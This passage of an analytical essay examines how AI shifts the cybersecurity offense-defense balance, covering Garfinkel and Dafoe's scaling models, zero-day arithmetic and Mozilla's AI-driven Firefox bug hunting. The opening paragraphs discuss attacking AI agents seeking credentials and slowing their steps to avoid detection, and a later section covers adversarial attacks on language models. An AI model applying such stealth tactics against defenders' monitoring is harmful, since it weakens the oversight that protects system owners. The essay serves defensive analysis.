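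The same exercise gives some evidence about u. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. Whether an agent is detected therefore depends partly on what the defender has installed. In November 2026 the NCSC still found attack tools easy to detect, but warned that this may change if their makers prioritize stealth.

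Long-running agents could also make slow intrusions cheaper. An intruder who takes one cautious step a day is harder to notice than one who takes ten in an hour, but few criminals would pay an expert to wait. An agent costs almost nothing while it waits. If the slower pace raises the chance of hiding each step from 80 to 95 percent, a single attempt in the earlier example succeeds 38 percent of the time instead of 7 percent, a larger gain than from making five independent attempts. But the delay also gives the defender more time to find the intruder by other means, such as a routine check, or to lock the intruder out by changing passwords.

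Defenders also hope to use AI to notice intruders, but early results were discouraging. Security Today (2026) reports that the security company Simbian tested 11 models in April on finding attacks in realistic computer records, and none passed. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, found an average of 46 percent of the evidence for each type of tactic. But the intruder's dilemma holds even if a defender finds only some of the evidence. If an intruder leaves five traces and the model has an independent 46 percent chance of finding each, it misses all five only about 5 percent of the time.

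The harder problem may be false alarms. If a company's systems record 100,000 events a day and the model wrongly flags one in 1,000, staff get 100 false alarms a day and can easily dismiss the one real sign of an intruder. Defenders need to notice only one such sign, but they also have to believe it and act before the intruder reaches the goal.

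## How the balance changes as both sides' effort grows

Attackers and defenders can both buy more resources, such as staff, computing time or copies of an AI model. If only the ratio of their efforts matters, equal growth doesn't change the balance. But in Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of invasion and hacking, equal growth helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

### Offensive, defensive and OD-scaling

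Garfinkel and Dafoe ask how their two measures of the balance change as the defender's investment, D, grows. Success-from-a-ratio holds the ratio between the two sides' investments constant. If the defender invests R times as much as the attacker, it is

F(D/R, D)

Ratio-for-success instead holds the result fixed and compares the investments needed to reach it. Scaling is offensive if either measure rises with D, meaning that attack is getting easier, and defensive if it falls. In offensive-then-defensive scaling (OD-scaling), the measure rises while investment is low and falls once investment is high enough.

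A wall along a border illustrates the idea. An invader can go around a wall that covers only half the border. Covering the whole border costs twice as much but makes the wall far more than twice as useful, because no gap remains. France's Maginot Line left the Belgian border open in 1940, partly because of the cost, and Germany's plan of attack took advantage of this. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that if both countries had spent twice as much, the defense would have done noticeably better.

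### Armies along a front

Their model of a ground invasion illustrates the same point with troops. They assume that only so many troops can usefully fight in one place, because crowded soldiers get in each other's way and make easy targets for artillery. They also assume defenders have a local advantage, so attackers must outnumber them by some ratio to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates as many as it can in a few places.

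In one version, the front has ten points, and attackers need a two-to-one advantage. A unit is the most troops that fit at one point. If each side has two units, the defender has 0.2 units at every point. The attacker sends a full unit to each of two points, loses 0.4 units at each, and gets 1.2 units through in total.

| Units on each side | Defenders at each point | Attackers who break through |
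|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With five units on each side, the defender has enough troops at every point to stop the largest force that can attack there. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this saturation. More troops no longer help the attacker, because no point has room for a larger attacking force.

The military writer Basil Liddell Hart argued in 1960 that defenders need a certain density of troops to hold a front. Biddle and colleagues later built a much more detailed model, with several dozen parameters, that also predicts OD-scaling. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate OD-scaling with the Allied landing in Normandy in 1944. The Allies used false information to make Germany spread its troops among many possible landing sites. With far more troops on both sides, Germany could have defended each site more comfortably, while the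 Allies were already short of space on one beach. With far fewer troops on both sides, the Allies might not have landed a large enough force to achieve their aims.

### Zero-days in a fixed pool of flaws

The model of hacking replaces points on a front with vulnerabilities. A program contains N of them, and each unit of effort finds one on average until none remain. The two sides search independently. The attacker acquires a zero-day by finding a vulnerability that the defender misses, so the expected number of zero-days is

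E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds. The rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort, the results are:

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

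As both sides work harder, the attacker finds more flaws, but the defender also knows about more of them. The attacker's expected number of zero-days rises until the defender has found half the flaws, then falls. If the attacker puts in four times the defender's effort, the number peaks sooner, when the defender has found only a quarter of the flaws. At that point the attacker has found all ten and expects 7.5 of them to be zero-days.

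Ratio-for-success follows the same pattern. When the defender has found two of the ten flaws, the attacker needs 1.25 units of effort to expect one zero-day. The attacker needs two units when the defender has found five flaws, and five units when the defender has found eight. When the defender has found nine, the attacker has to find all ten, and if the defender has found more than nine, no amount of effort is enough.

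Anderson's example of the two bug hunters belongs at the low end of this range. With the arithmetic corrected, Paddy finds one bug while Brian finds 10,000 of the million, so Paddy can expect 0.99 zero-days. The formula shows what happens if both do more testing:

| Testing, compared with Anderson's example | Share of bugs Brian finds | Paddy's expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1% | 0.99 |
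| 10 times | 10% | 9 |
| 50 times | 50% | 25 |
| 90 times | 90% | 9 |
| 100 times | 100% | 0 |

Brian does 10,000 times as much testing as Paddy in every row. Anderson's pessimism is right for a defender who has covered 1 percent of the bugs, and at that level Brian's position would get worse if both sides tested ten times as much. But this doesn't mean defense is hopeless at every level of effort.

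The formula overestimates Brian's share of the bugs at high levels of testing, because it assumes that testers never find the same bug twice. If bugs turn up at random, as in Anderson's version, Brian finds only 63 percent of them after a hundredfold increase in testing, which leaves Paddy with about 37 zero-days. Paddy's expected number falls below one only when both do about 650 times as much testing. Garfinkel and Dafoe also considered diminishing returns and concluded that the basic pattern still holds. But diminishing returns can greatly delay the point at which growth starts to help the defender.

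### When to expect OD-scaling

Garfinkel and Dafoe generalize the two models by treating any defender as having an attack surface made up of separate points, each of which both sides can cover to some degree. They give four conditions that together are enough to produce OD-scaling:

- **Local defense superiority.** Where the defender has covered a point as fully as possible, attacking it achieves almost nothing. A flaw that the defender has found and fixed is no use to the attacker.
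- **Defensive saturation.** At some level of investment, the defender covers every point this fully.
- **Gap exploitation.** At some lower level, the attacker is likely to cover at least one point much better than the defender does, and so achieves something there.
- **Aggregative success.** The attack as a whole achieves something if it succeeds at even one point, and almost nothing if it fails at all of them.

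If neither side invests anything, the attacker achieves nothing. At some higher level of investment, the attacker succeeds at one point the defender has left open (gap exploitation), and that counts as success overall (aggregative success). At a still higher level, the defender covers every point and the attack fails everywhere. The attacker's expected success must therefore rise and later fall as both sides invest more.

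The argument doesn't show how much the defender must invest to reach saturation, or whether any defender could invest that much. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a conflict that doesn't meet one of them might still show OD-scaling for another reason.

Missile defense probably fails the saturation condition. Suppose an attacker fires A missiles at a warship, and the ship fires D missiles to intercept them, divided equally among the attacking missiles. If each interceptor has probability P of destroying its target, and each surviving missile has probability Q of hitting the ship, the expected number of hits is

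E[S] = QA(1 − P)^(D/A)

If P and Q are both one half, the ship can expect 2.5 hits when the attacker fires ten missiles and the ship fires ten interceptors, and 25 hits when each side fires 100. Firing two interceptors at every missile halves both numbers, but a tenfold increase on both sides still produces ten times as many hits. The share of missiles that get through depends only on the ratio D/A, so if the ratio stays the same, the number of hits grows in proportion to the size of the attack.

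To reach saturation, the ship would need to surround itself with so many interceptors that nothing could pass between them. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible, because interceptors would get in each other's way and sometimes destroy one another.

Garfinkel and Dafoe think OD-scaling is plausible for swarms of armed drones, but far from certain. Defending drones could coordinate their movements, hover around a target and deal with several attackers in turn, so they might eventually fill the airspace in a way that missiles can't. The scenario was speculative when Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote in 2019, and it matters less if defenders rely mainly on guns instead of their own swarms.

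### How technology changes the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe describe three ways technology can affect the balance. It can create a new form of conflict, as computers did with hacking. It can change an existing form of conflict, so that the same investments produce a different result, as new weapons did for infantry between the mid-nineteenth century and the First World War. Or it can increase how much both sides invest, by making them richer or by making each dollar buy more.

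In a shorter essay from the same year, Garfinkel and Dafoe relate this to the political scientist Samuel Huntington's distinction between qualitative and quantitative arms races. The dreadnought, a new kind of battleship, was a qualitative change in naval warfare. Britain and Germany then competed quantitatively, by building more of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growth in quantity to be easier to predict than qualitative change, because a new kind of weapon also requires new tactics, which armies discover partly by trial and error.

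Progress in AI is partly growth of this kind. If a tool finds flaws at a tenth the previous cost, both sides can search as if their budgets had grown tenfold. Running another copy of a program also costs much less than training another expert. By Garfinkel and Dafoe's reasoning, better tools for finding flaws would probably help attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run.

But AI would also change the contest success function in the defender's favor if automated tools lead both sides to the same flaws more often than human experts did. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that this could offset the attackers' early gains, and call the short-run effect ambiguous.

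### Money, capability and copies

A and D each represent effort as a single quantity, but effort that depends on AI can grow in several ways. Someone can spend more money, use a more capable model or run more copies of the same one.

Money is the least direct measure of effort, because what a dollar buys changes quickly and the two sides may spend it differently. *The Adversarial Discount*, a model of investment in security discussed below, therefore measures how intensively each side deploys AI and leaves the conversion from dollars as a separate question.

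Running more copies speeds up a search, but often with diminishing returns. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, describe the rate at which a searcher finds new flaws in a program as

R = Ct^(−α)

where t is the time already spent searching, C is the initial rate, and α measures how quickly the remaining flaws become harder to find. People competing for rewards in bug bounty programs had an α of about 0.4. The number of flaws they find then grows roughly as search time to the power 0.6. Ten times as much searching yields about four times as many flaws, and finding ten times as many takes about 46 times as much searching.

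When α is above one, the search eventually finds almost nothing new. Experiments with simple fuzzers, programs that feed random variations of an input to software until it crashes, gave α values between two and four. Lohn and Jackson calculate that such a fuzzer reaches this point after a few months, so running more copies only gets it there sooner.

A more capable model may lower α by finding kinds of flaws that earlier tools missed. With an α of 0.04, ten times as much searching would yield about nine times as many flaws. But Lohn and Jackson warn that more creative tools could keep turning up new flaws for attackers to exploit. A company that wants to leave attackers few flaws after release may do better with a faster tool than a more creative one.

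In the zero-day model, running more copies increases A and D, while a better model may also increase N, the number of flaws that either side can find. Suppose each side has found eight of ten flaws, so the attacker expects 1.6 zero-days. A new model then makes it possible to find ten harder flaws as well. The attacker's expected number rises to 4.8 with the same effort, and it is still 3.2 if both sides double their effort. Each generation of models could therefore move the contest back toward the point where more effort on both sides helps attackers, even if defenders had found nearly all the flaws that the previous generation could find.

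This can continue only as long as better models keep finding more. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that the offense-defense balance may be especially decisive when a field approaches a performance ceiling. Well-funded defenders can often rely on having a better model than most attackers, but that advantage is small or absent near the ceiling.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) studies attackers who search for text that makes a language model give a wrong answer, and defenders who train the model on examples of such attacks. For a model of a given size, when the defender doubles the computing power it uses for this training, the attacker needs less than twice as much as before to keep succeeding 2 percent of the time. The attacker therefore gains an advantage if both sides double their computing power. But larger models shift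 the balance toward the defender, and if that trend continues, attacks will eventually require more computing power than defense.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports newer measurements that support the same conclusion. The computing power needed to bring a spam-detecting model up to a set level of resistance to attack grew more slowly than the model did. As a share of the computing power used to train the model, it fell from about 0.3 percent for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for the largest. Two of the other three tasks gave similar results, and the third was inconclusive. These experiments used simple tasks and particular methods of attack, so they are weak evidence of how hacking will scale, but they show why "both sides doubled their effort" is an incomplete description.

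More copies also allow more attacks, but defenders can sometimes offset a huge number of attacks with a modest change. If each layer of defense independently stops 90 percent of the intruders who reach it, one more layer offsets a tenfold increase in attacks, and two offset a hundredfold increase. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that relative speed matters even more. In its model, a small change in how fast defenders detect intruders, relative to how fast intruders get past each defense, has the same effect as an exponential change in the number of attacks. Defenders can also slow an attack, for example by locking accounts, limiting transfers or requiring a person to approve risky actions.

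### If new flaws keep appearing

The zero-day model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. In practice, programmers keep writing code, and AI helps them write more of it. Dropping this assumption shifts the model's balance toward attackers, because the defender has to secure a growing amount of code.

Suppose the number of flaws grows as fast as the two sides' effort, so that each side always finds a fifth of them. The attacker's expected number of zero-days is then 0.8 times its effort, however large that effort becomes, so the scaling is purely offensive, as with missiles.

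*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) includes this in a model of a company's computers. If no new flaws appear, all of them are eventually found, but if they keep appearing, the pressure can continue indefinitely. The company can also remove flaws without finding them, by retiring old programs or simplifying their design.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves more generally that a defender eventually covers every point of a finite attack surface if each remaining weakness always has some minimum chance of discovery, repairs work, and later changes don't undo them. If the surface grows without limit, the defender can still eventually cover any particular weakness, but at any given time others remain. Saturation is therefore realistic only if defenders find and fix flaws faster than new ones appear. Garfinkel and Dafoe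 are optimistic about the long run on the same condition.

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how damage can rise even if the balance doesn't change. When new flaws, attacks and repairs all come four times as fast, the number of open flaws stays the same, but successful exploits rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. The balance is unchanged because attackers exploit about 41 percent of new flaws in both cases, but the second case has four times as many new flaws. If new flaws and attacks speed up but repairs don't, exploits rise to 13.23 per unit of time, or about 66 percent of new flaws.

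### If both sides find the same flaws

The assumption that the two sides find flaws independently could be wrong in either direction. In the example with ten flaws, if each side finds five independently, the attacker has 2.5 zero-days on average. It would have none if both sides found the same five, and five if it found the five that the defender missed.

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that more overlap between the flaws attackers and defenders find favors the defender. The security researcher Timothée Chauvin expects considerable overlap when both sides examine the same code with the same AI model. His *Vulnerabilities and exploits* describes OD-scaling as a move from sparse to dense sampling. The two sides rarely find the same flaws when each examines only a small part of the code, but they must when both examine nearly all of it. Past overlap seems to have been low. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market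 Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* gives figures of 9 percent for young software and 0.8 percent for mature software.

But attackers can deliberately reduce the overlap. Chauvin points out that they already concentrate on code they know defenders haven't fuzzed. An attacker could do the same with AI by using a different model from the defender's, or by directing the model to parts of a program that the defender's tools handle badly. Using the same model as attackers therefore helps defenders most when attackers can't tell where defenders have looked.

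### If timing matters

The zero-day model has a single round, so a flaw that both sides find counts as harmless even if the attacker found it months earlier. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that adding rounds wouldn't usually change the basic pattern, but they haven't examined this in depth.

If the pool of flaws is fixed, more rounds eventually help the defender because its discoveries accumulate. If each side finds two of the ten flaws per round, the attacker holds an average of 1.6 zero-days after one round, 2.4 after two and none after five. Greater effort on both sides shortens the period in which the attacker holds zero-days. However, if both search equally fast, the attacker still finds about half the flaws first and can use each one until the defender finds it too. The zero in the original table therefore understates the damage done along the way.

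If the defender finds flaws at rate d and the attacker at rate a, the defender finds a new flaw first with probability d / (d + a). At rates of 0.25 and 0.4, that is about 38 percent. The probability stays the same if both rates double or grow by any other common factor.

Finding a flaw first doesn't help defenders until they have repaired it. The zero-day model assumes instant repair, which favors the defender. CSET's *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a summary of Lohn and Jackson's research, estimates that if AI wrote both exploits and patches instantly, 30 percent more systems would be exposed after 100 days, because users would still take time to install the patches.

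*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) combines slow discovery, a queue for repairs and a continuing supply of new flaws. In the model, attackers exploiting a flaw attract others, so a flaw becomes more dangerous the longer it stays open. The paper starts with an example in which attackers exploit each flaw an average of 34 times before the defender patches it, and then doubles both sides' capabilities.

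| Rate | Before | After doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the number of attackers | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Defender's discovery of flaws | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Defender's repairs, allowing for the queue | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Average exploits per flaw | 34 | No upper limit |

The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the defender's rates of finding and repairing flaws both exceed the growth rate of attackers. Doubling makes repair fast enough, but attackers now multiply faster than the defender finds flaws. A few flaws that stay hidden for a long time then attract so many attackers that the average is infinite, even though most flaws suffer far fewer exploits.

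The result depends on what Cosandal and colleagues choose to double. The rate at which existing attackers attract new ones rises from 0.40 to 0.80, but attackers still leave at a rate of 0.25, so their net growth more than triples. If the rate of leaving and the supply of new flaws doubled too, everything would happen twice as fast and the average would stay at 34. The number of attackers can't grow forever, and Cosandal and colleagues offer another version of the model in which attackers lose interest. Their example is best read as a warning that equal improvements can leave a defender with a new bottleneck, not as a forecast of unlimited damage.

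### If some defenders don't invest

Equal growth also assumes that defenders respond. If a defender still finds only one of ten flaws while the attacker's effort grows from one unit to ten, the expected number of zero-days rises from 0.9 to 9 and never falls. Some of Murphy and Stone's trailing-edge organizations roughly fit this description.

Attackers also respond to the defender's effort. In the zero-day model, each additional unit of the attacker's effort yields fewer zero-days as the defender finds more flaws, which gives the attacker a reason to stop. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) instead assumes that attackers use AI partly to erode the defender's own AI. The more AI the defender deploys, the more there is to erode, so the defender's investment encourages the attacker to invest too. If that is right, a defender has to spend more to get ahead than it would against an attacker whose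 effort is fixed.

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone with an interest in patching a program as one defender. This makes sense for finding flaws. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, expects defensive AI systems to become more powerful if they share discoveries and updates. But users who install patches late or never don't get the same protection, and attackers can study each published patch to learn about the flaw it fixes.

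## Whether software flaws can be exhausted

In the zero-day model, defenders gain the advantage in the long run only if a program has a fixed number of flaws and they can find nearly all of them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, used to regard this as unrealistic and aimed to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. In 2026 it changed its mind. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all.

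### Mozilla's case

In February 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox for bugs and sent Mozilla 112 reports in two weeks. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), 22 of the bugs Mozilla fixed were security flaws. Those fixes went into Firefox 148.

Mozilla then built its own search system, in which many copies of a model each search one file for flaws at the same time. When a copy finds a possible flaw, it writes and runs a test to try to trigger the flaw. This filters out most of the plausible but wrong reports that had made earlier AI searches impractical. Using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities and fixed them in Firefox 150.

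Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives monthly totals. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. The April fixes came from these sources:

| How the bug was found | Security bugs fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
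| Mozilla's system with other AI models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mozilla's argument that the supply of software flaws is limited is based on which flaws can exist, not on how many have been found. Fuzzers test some parts of a browser much better than others, so only experts reading the code could find some flaws. An attacker could pay an expert to spend months looking for one such flaw, while Mozilla couldn't pay experts to study the whole browser that closely. Mozilla has found no category or complexity of vulnerability that people can find and Mythos Preview can't, nor has it seen the model find one that an elite researcher couldn't have. If both observations hold in general, the only flaws that exist are those a very good human researcher could find, and machines can now search for all of them cheaply.

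However, the first observation is about kinds of flaws, and a model that can find every kind may still miss many individual flaws. The second depends on Firefox's design. Mozilla expects no entirely new forms of vulnerability because programmers designed the browser in modules that people can reason about.

Not all of the 271 bugs would let an attacker take over a computer. Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It doesn't usually build exploits to check its ratings, and assumes that any bug with certain warning signs, such as particular kinds of crash, could be exploitable with enough effort.

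### Whether discoveries are falling

If Firefox has a finite number of bugs and Mozilla doesn't add new ones too quickly, discoveries should eventually decline. In May 2026, Mozilla wrote that it had not found all the old bugs in Firefox and was still searching only selected areas of the code. Bug counts for later releases are hard to compare with April's because Mozilla changed how it counts.

Published counts of Firefox vulnerabilities rose between June and October 2026, but a change in how Mozilla reports them could explain some or all of the increase. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026061653* (2026) listed 42 vulnerabilities in mid-June, and Mozilla (2026) listed 63 entries for Firefox 153 in July. By late October the figure for Firefox 159 was 167, according to Arghire (2026) in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*. Three of the July entries were groups that each covered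 an unstated number of bugs. Mozilla has since begun publishing a separate entry for each memory error it finds itself, according to its *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026). Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that such counts alone are not a reliable measure of security.

The October figure, which counts one entry per bug, is more useful on its own. That release came two weeks after the previous one and fixed several times as many flaws as Mozilla used to fix in a month. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reports that Mozilla rated 108 of the 167 flaws (65 percent) as high severity, about the same share as in April (66 percent of 271). One might expect that share to have dropped if Mozilla had already found most of the serious flaws.

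In late November, Firefox's engineers spent 27 percent of their effort fixing security flaws, up from about 10 percent a year earlier (何, 2026, *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*). Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, was still fairly optimistic, because AI was letting the team fix weaknesses before attackers used them.

Google's Chrome browser offers a weak hint that the number of security fixes per release is declining. *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 stable releases combined. That is an average of 536 per release. Chrome 152, released in August, included 327 security fixes (Google, 2026). One smaller release isn't a trend, and 327 is still a very large number.

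### The lesson of fuzzing

Even a clear decline might show only that one method had run out of flaws to find. Fuzzing is a precedent. Lohn and Jackson calculated that a simple fuzzer finds almost nothing new after a few months, but AI models found serious flaws in parts of Firefox that Mozilla and outside researchers had already fuzzed extensively. One bug in Mozilla's sample occurs when a table has more than 65,535 rows, too many for the space the browser reserves for counting them. Fuzzers missed it for years, even though an extremely small test can trigger it. Another bug in the sample had been in the code for 20 years.

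The results for AI models so far look similar. Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in Firefox, and Mythos Preview found 271 soon afterward. Some of the increase came from a wider search and better tools, since Mozilla's own system had also found many flaws with Opus 4.6. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that a third model, from OpenAI, was still finding flaws after Mozilla had fixed the Mythos bugs. People outside Mozilla also kept finding flaws, including most of the 60 individually credited bugs in Firefox 153.

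All of this fits the possibility that each new generation of tools makes more flaws findable. It doesn't refute Mozilla, which never said that it had finished. Mozilla would answer that current models can do everything a human expert can, which fuzzers never could. The disagreement is therefore about whether human experts could find every flaw that a tool can. Mozilla is wrong if later models find many flaws that expert reviewers agree they could not have found, but it is probably right if those models mostly find more examples of familiar mistakes, and fewer of them each time.

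A moderate decline in the rate of discovery wouldn't show whether flaws can be exhausted. In Lohn and Jackson's formula, if α is 0.4, as in bug bounty programs, the rate falls by 60 percent when the total time spent searching grows tenfold, but the number of flaws found still grows without limit. The total levels off only if α is above one, which means the rate falls by more than 90 percent for every tenfold increase in searching. The drop from 536 to 327 fixes per Chrome release is far too small to distinguish between these cases, even if Google had searched the same code with the same tools throughout.

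Josh Aas of the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) is impressed by the tools but doesn't share Mozilla's confidence about the outcome. In ISRG's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), Aas doubts that human researchers would now be more effective than AI at reducing a program's vulnerabilities, and writes that nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more overall.

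### Estimating how many flaws remain

A better way to estimate the number of flaws is to compare two independent searches of the same code. Biologists use a similar method to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that one search finds 200 flaws and another finds 150, with 30 in common. The second search found 30 of the 200 flaws already known from the first, or 15 percent. If it also found 15 percent of all the flaws in the program, its 150 discoveries imply a total of 150 / 0.15 = 1,000. In general, the estimate is

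N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that the two searches found and m is the number they both found. Here the two searches found 320 different flaws between them, so about 680 remain.

The method assumes that finding a flaw in one search doesn't make the other search more likely to find it too. In practice, some flaws are easier to find than others, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose a program has 400 easy flaws and 1,600 hard ones, and each search finds a random half of the easy flaws and none of the hard ones. Each search finds 200 flaws, with about 100 in common, so the estimate is 200 × 200 / 100 = 400, while the true number is 2,000. Two searches with the same AI model are especially likely to have this problem, because they probably miss the same flaws.

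The estimate can also be too high. If an attacker deliberately searches where the defender hasn't, they will find few of the same flaws. Chance also matters a great deal when the overlap is small. With 20 flaws in common instead of 30, the estimate in the first example rises from 1,000 to 1,500.

The Firefox results can't be put into the formula because Mozilla fixed the Mythos bugs before OpenAI's model found its 81. The later search could not have found the Mythos bugs again, however many flaws Firefox had. Each of the 81 bugs was either missed by the April search or added later, but the count doesn't show how many remain. To estimate that number, Mozilla would have to give two different models the same old version of Firefox and compare their lists before fixing anything. This would take little work compared with fixing hundreds of bugs, and repeating it on later versions would be a much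 better test of whether the number of flaws is shrinking than counting the fixes in each release.

### Whether searchers find the same flaws

Overlap also favors the defender, as Garfinkel and Dafoe showed, because patching a flaw that both sides know about wastes the attacker's work. If the attacker finds 150 flaws and the defender finds and patches 200, the attacker keeps 120 when the two have 30 flaws in common, but only 30 when they have 120 in common.

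Historically, only a modest share of software flaws were found independently by more than one party, though estimates vary. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), one of the higher estimates, found that 15 to 20 percent of the vulnerabilities in its data were independently rediscovered within a year. If defenders found and patched 20 percent of an attacker's secret flaws, or zero-days, each year, about a third would still work after five years. If AI raised that rate to 80 percent, only 4 percent would still work after two years. Governments and criminals would then have much less reason to collect zero-days for later use.

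A test from June 2026 suggests that the flaws attackers and defenders find overlap only partly, even when both use the same model. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) ran each of six tools five times on each of ten small JavaScript projects. The reference list was the 44 findings from one of these tools, Snyk Code, a conventional program that checks source code against fixed rules. The best AI configuration found 81 percent of them. Nearly half of the reports that came only from AI models appeared in just one of five identical scans.

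Some of those reports may have been false alarms, which would vary more than real flaws. The test also favors Snyk's own product, since a model got no credit for finding a real flaw that was missing from the list. Models have also improved since June. Still, the test is good evidence that one scan finds only some of the flaws a model can find.

Defenders can respond by scanning repeatedly. Suppose each scan has an independent 20 percent chance of finding a given flaw. If both sides scan once, the defender has a 20 percent chance of finding a flaw that the attacker has found. That chance rises to 67 percent if the defender scans five times, and to 99 percent with 20 scans. Repeated scanning raises an attacker's chances in the same way, but the attacker gains nothing from finding flaws that the defender has already removed.

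Repeating a scan helps only when a model misses flaws at random. In the largest project in the Snyk test, the best-performing model repeatedly missed the same two types of flaw, one of which can let an intruder read files outside the folder that a program is supposed to use. A different model might find flaws that the first never notices, and so might an attacker who uses it. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), the company has adapted its search system to work with several models, both proprietary and open-weight, to use their different strengths.

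### How much defenders gain without finding everything

Defenders don't have to find every flaw if an attacker needs several at once. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to take over the code that displays a page and another to escape the sandbox.

Suppose an attack requires two kinds of flaw, the software has ten of each, and any flaw of one kind works with any flaw of the other. An attacker then has 100 possible combinations. If the defender removes half the flaws of each kind, 25 combinations remain, and if the defender removes 90 percent, only one remains. Removing the same share of flaws helps less in software with fewer layers, where one flaw may be enough for an attack.

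A change in design can also defeat a whole group of attacks, including those that nobody has found yet. Researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering prototypes, the templates from which the browser's more privileged code builds its objects. Mozilla made these prototypes unchangeable by default instead of fixing the problems one at a time. In the logs of Mozilla's AI searches, models tried this route many times and failed. This is some of the best evidence in Mozilla's account that defense can improve permanently, because it doesn't depend on how many flaws remain.

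### New code and new flaws

A finite number of flaws today is little comfort if programmers keep adding more. Suppose that they add a steady number each month, and that the defender removes a constant share of all the flaws present. The pool then settles at the size where additions and removals are equal:

remaining flaws = new flaws per month / share removed per month

If software gains 20 new flaws a month and defenders remove 10 percent of the existing flaws each month, the number settles at about 200. If better tools raise the share removed to 50 percent, it falls to 40. Better tools can therefore help defenders a great deal even though they never remove every flaw.

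AI affects both parts of this fraction. Even if AI-written code has fewer flaws per line, programmers may produce so much more code that the number of new flaws rises. If they use AI to write five times as much code with half as many flaws per line, they add 50 flaws a month instead of 20. If 50 percent of flaws are removed each month, the pool grows from 40 to 100.

The remedy is to check code before releasing it. If a scan catches 80 percent of the 50 new flaws each month, only ten reach users, and the pool shrinks to 20. Google already does this for Chrome. Its models scan every code change in its testing system and stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities, one of them critical, from reaching users in May 2026, according to the technology site Android Authority. Mozilla planned to scan changes to Firefox the same way.

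The Chrome figure is a minimum for the rate at which programmers add flaws, because it excludes flaws the scans missed. Programmers were adding about 40 a month if the scans caught half, or about 200 if they caught a tenth. Both numbers are well below the average of 536 fixes per release in Chrome 149 and 150, which suggests that much of the surge came from an old backlog. The ages of some of the bugs support this. Google found a way out of Chrome's sandbox that had been in the code for more than 13 years, and Mozilla found a bug that was 15 years old. Defenders only have to remove such a backlog once, so the number of fixes could fall a long way before it levels off at the rate at which programmers add new flaws.

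Mozilla itself notes that AI-written code creates another difficulty for its argument. If AI does more of the programming, software may become too complicated for people to understand, and its bugs may grow more complicated at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Human understanding would then no longer limit what kinds of flaws can exist. Mozilla concludes that developers of critical software must keep it comprehensible. That choice belongs to the developers, and competition may push some of them to choose speed instead.

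Firefox is also a favorable case. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Mozilla free access to advanced models, and more than 100 people contributed code to the spring repairs. A project with two volunteers might never come close to fixing all its flaws, even if their number is finite.

### Proofs in place of searches

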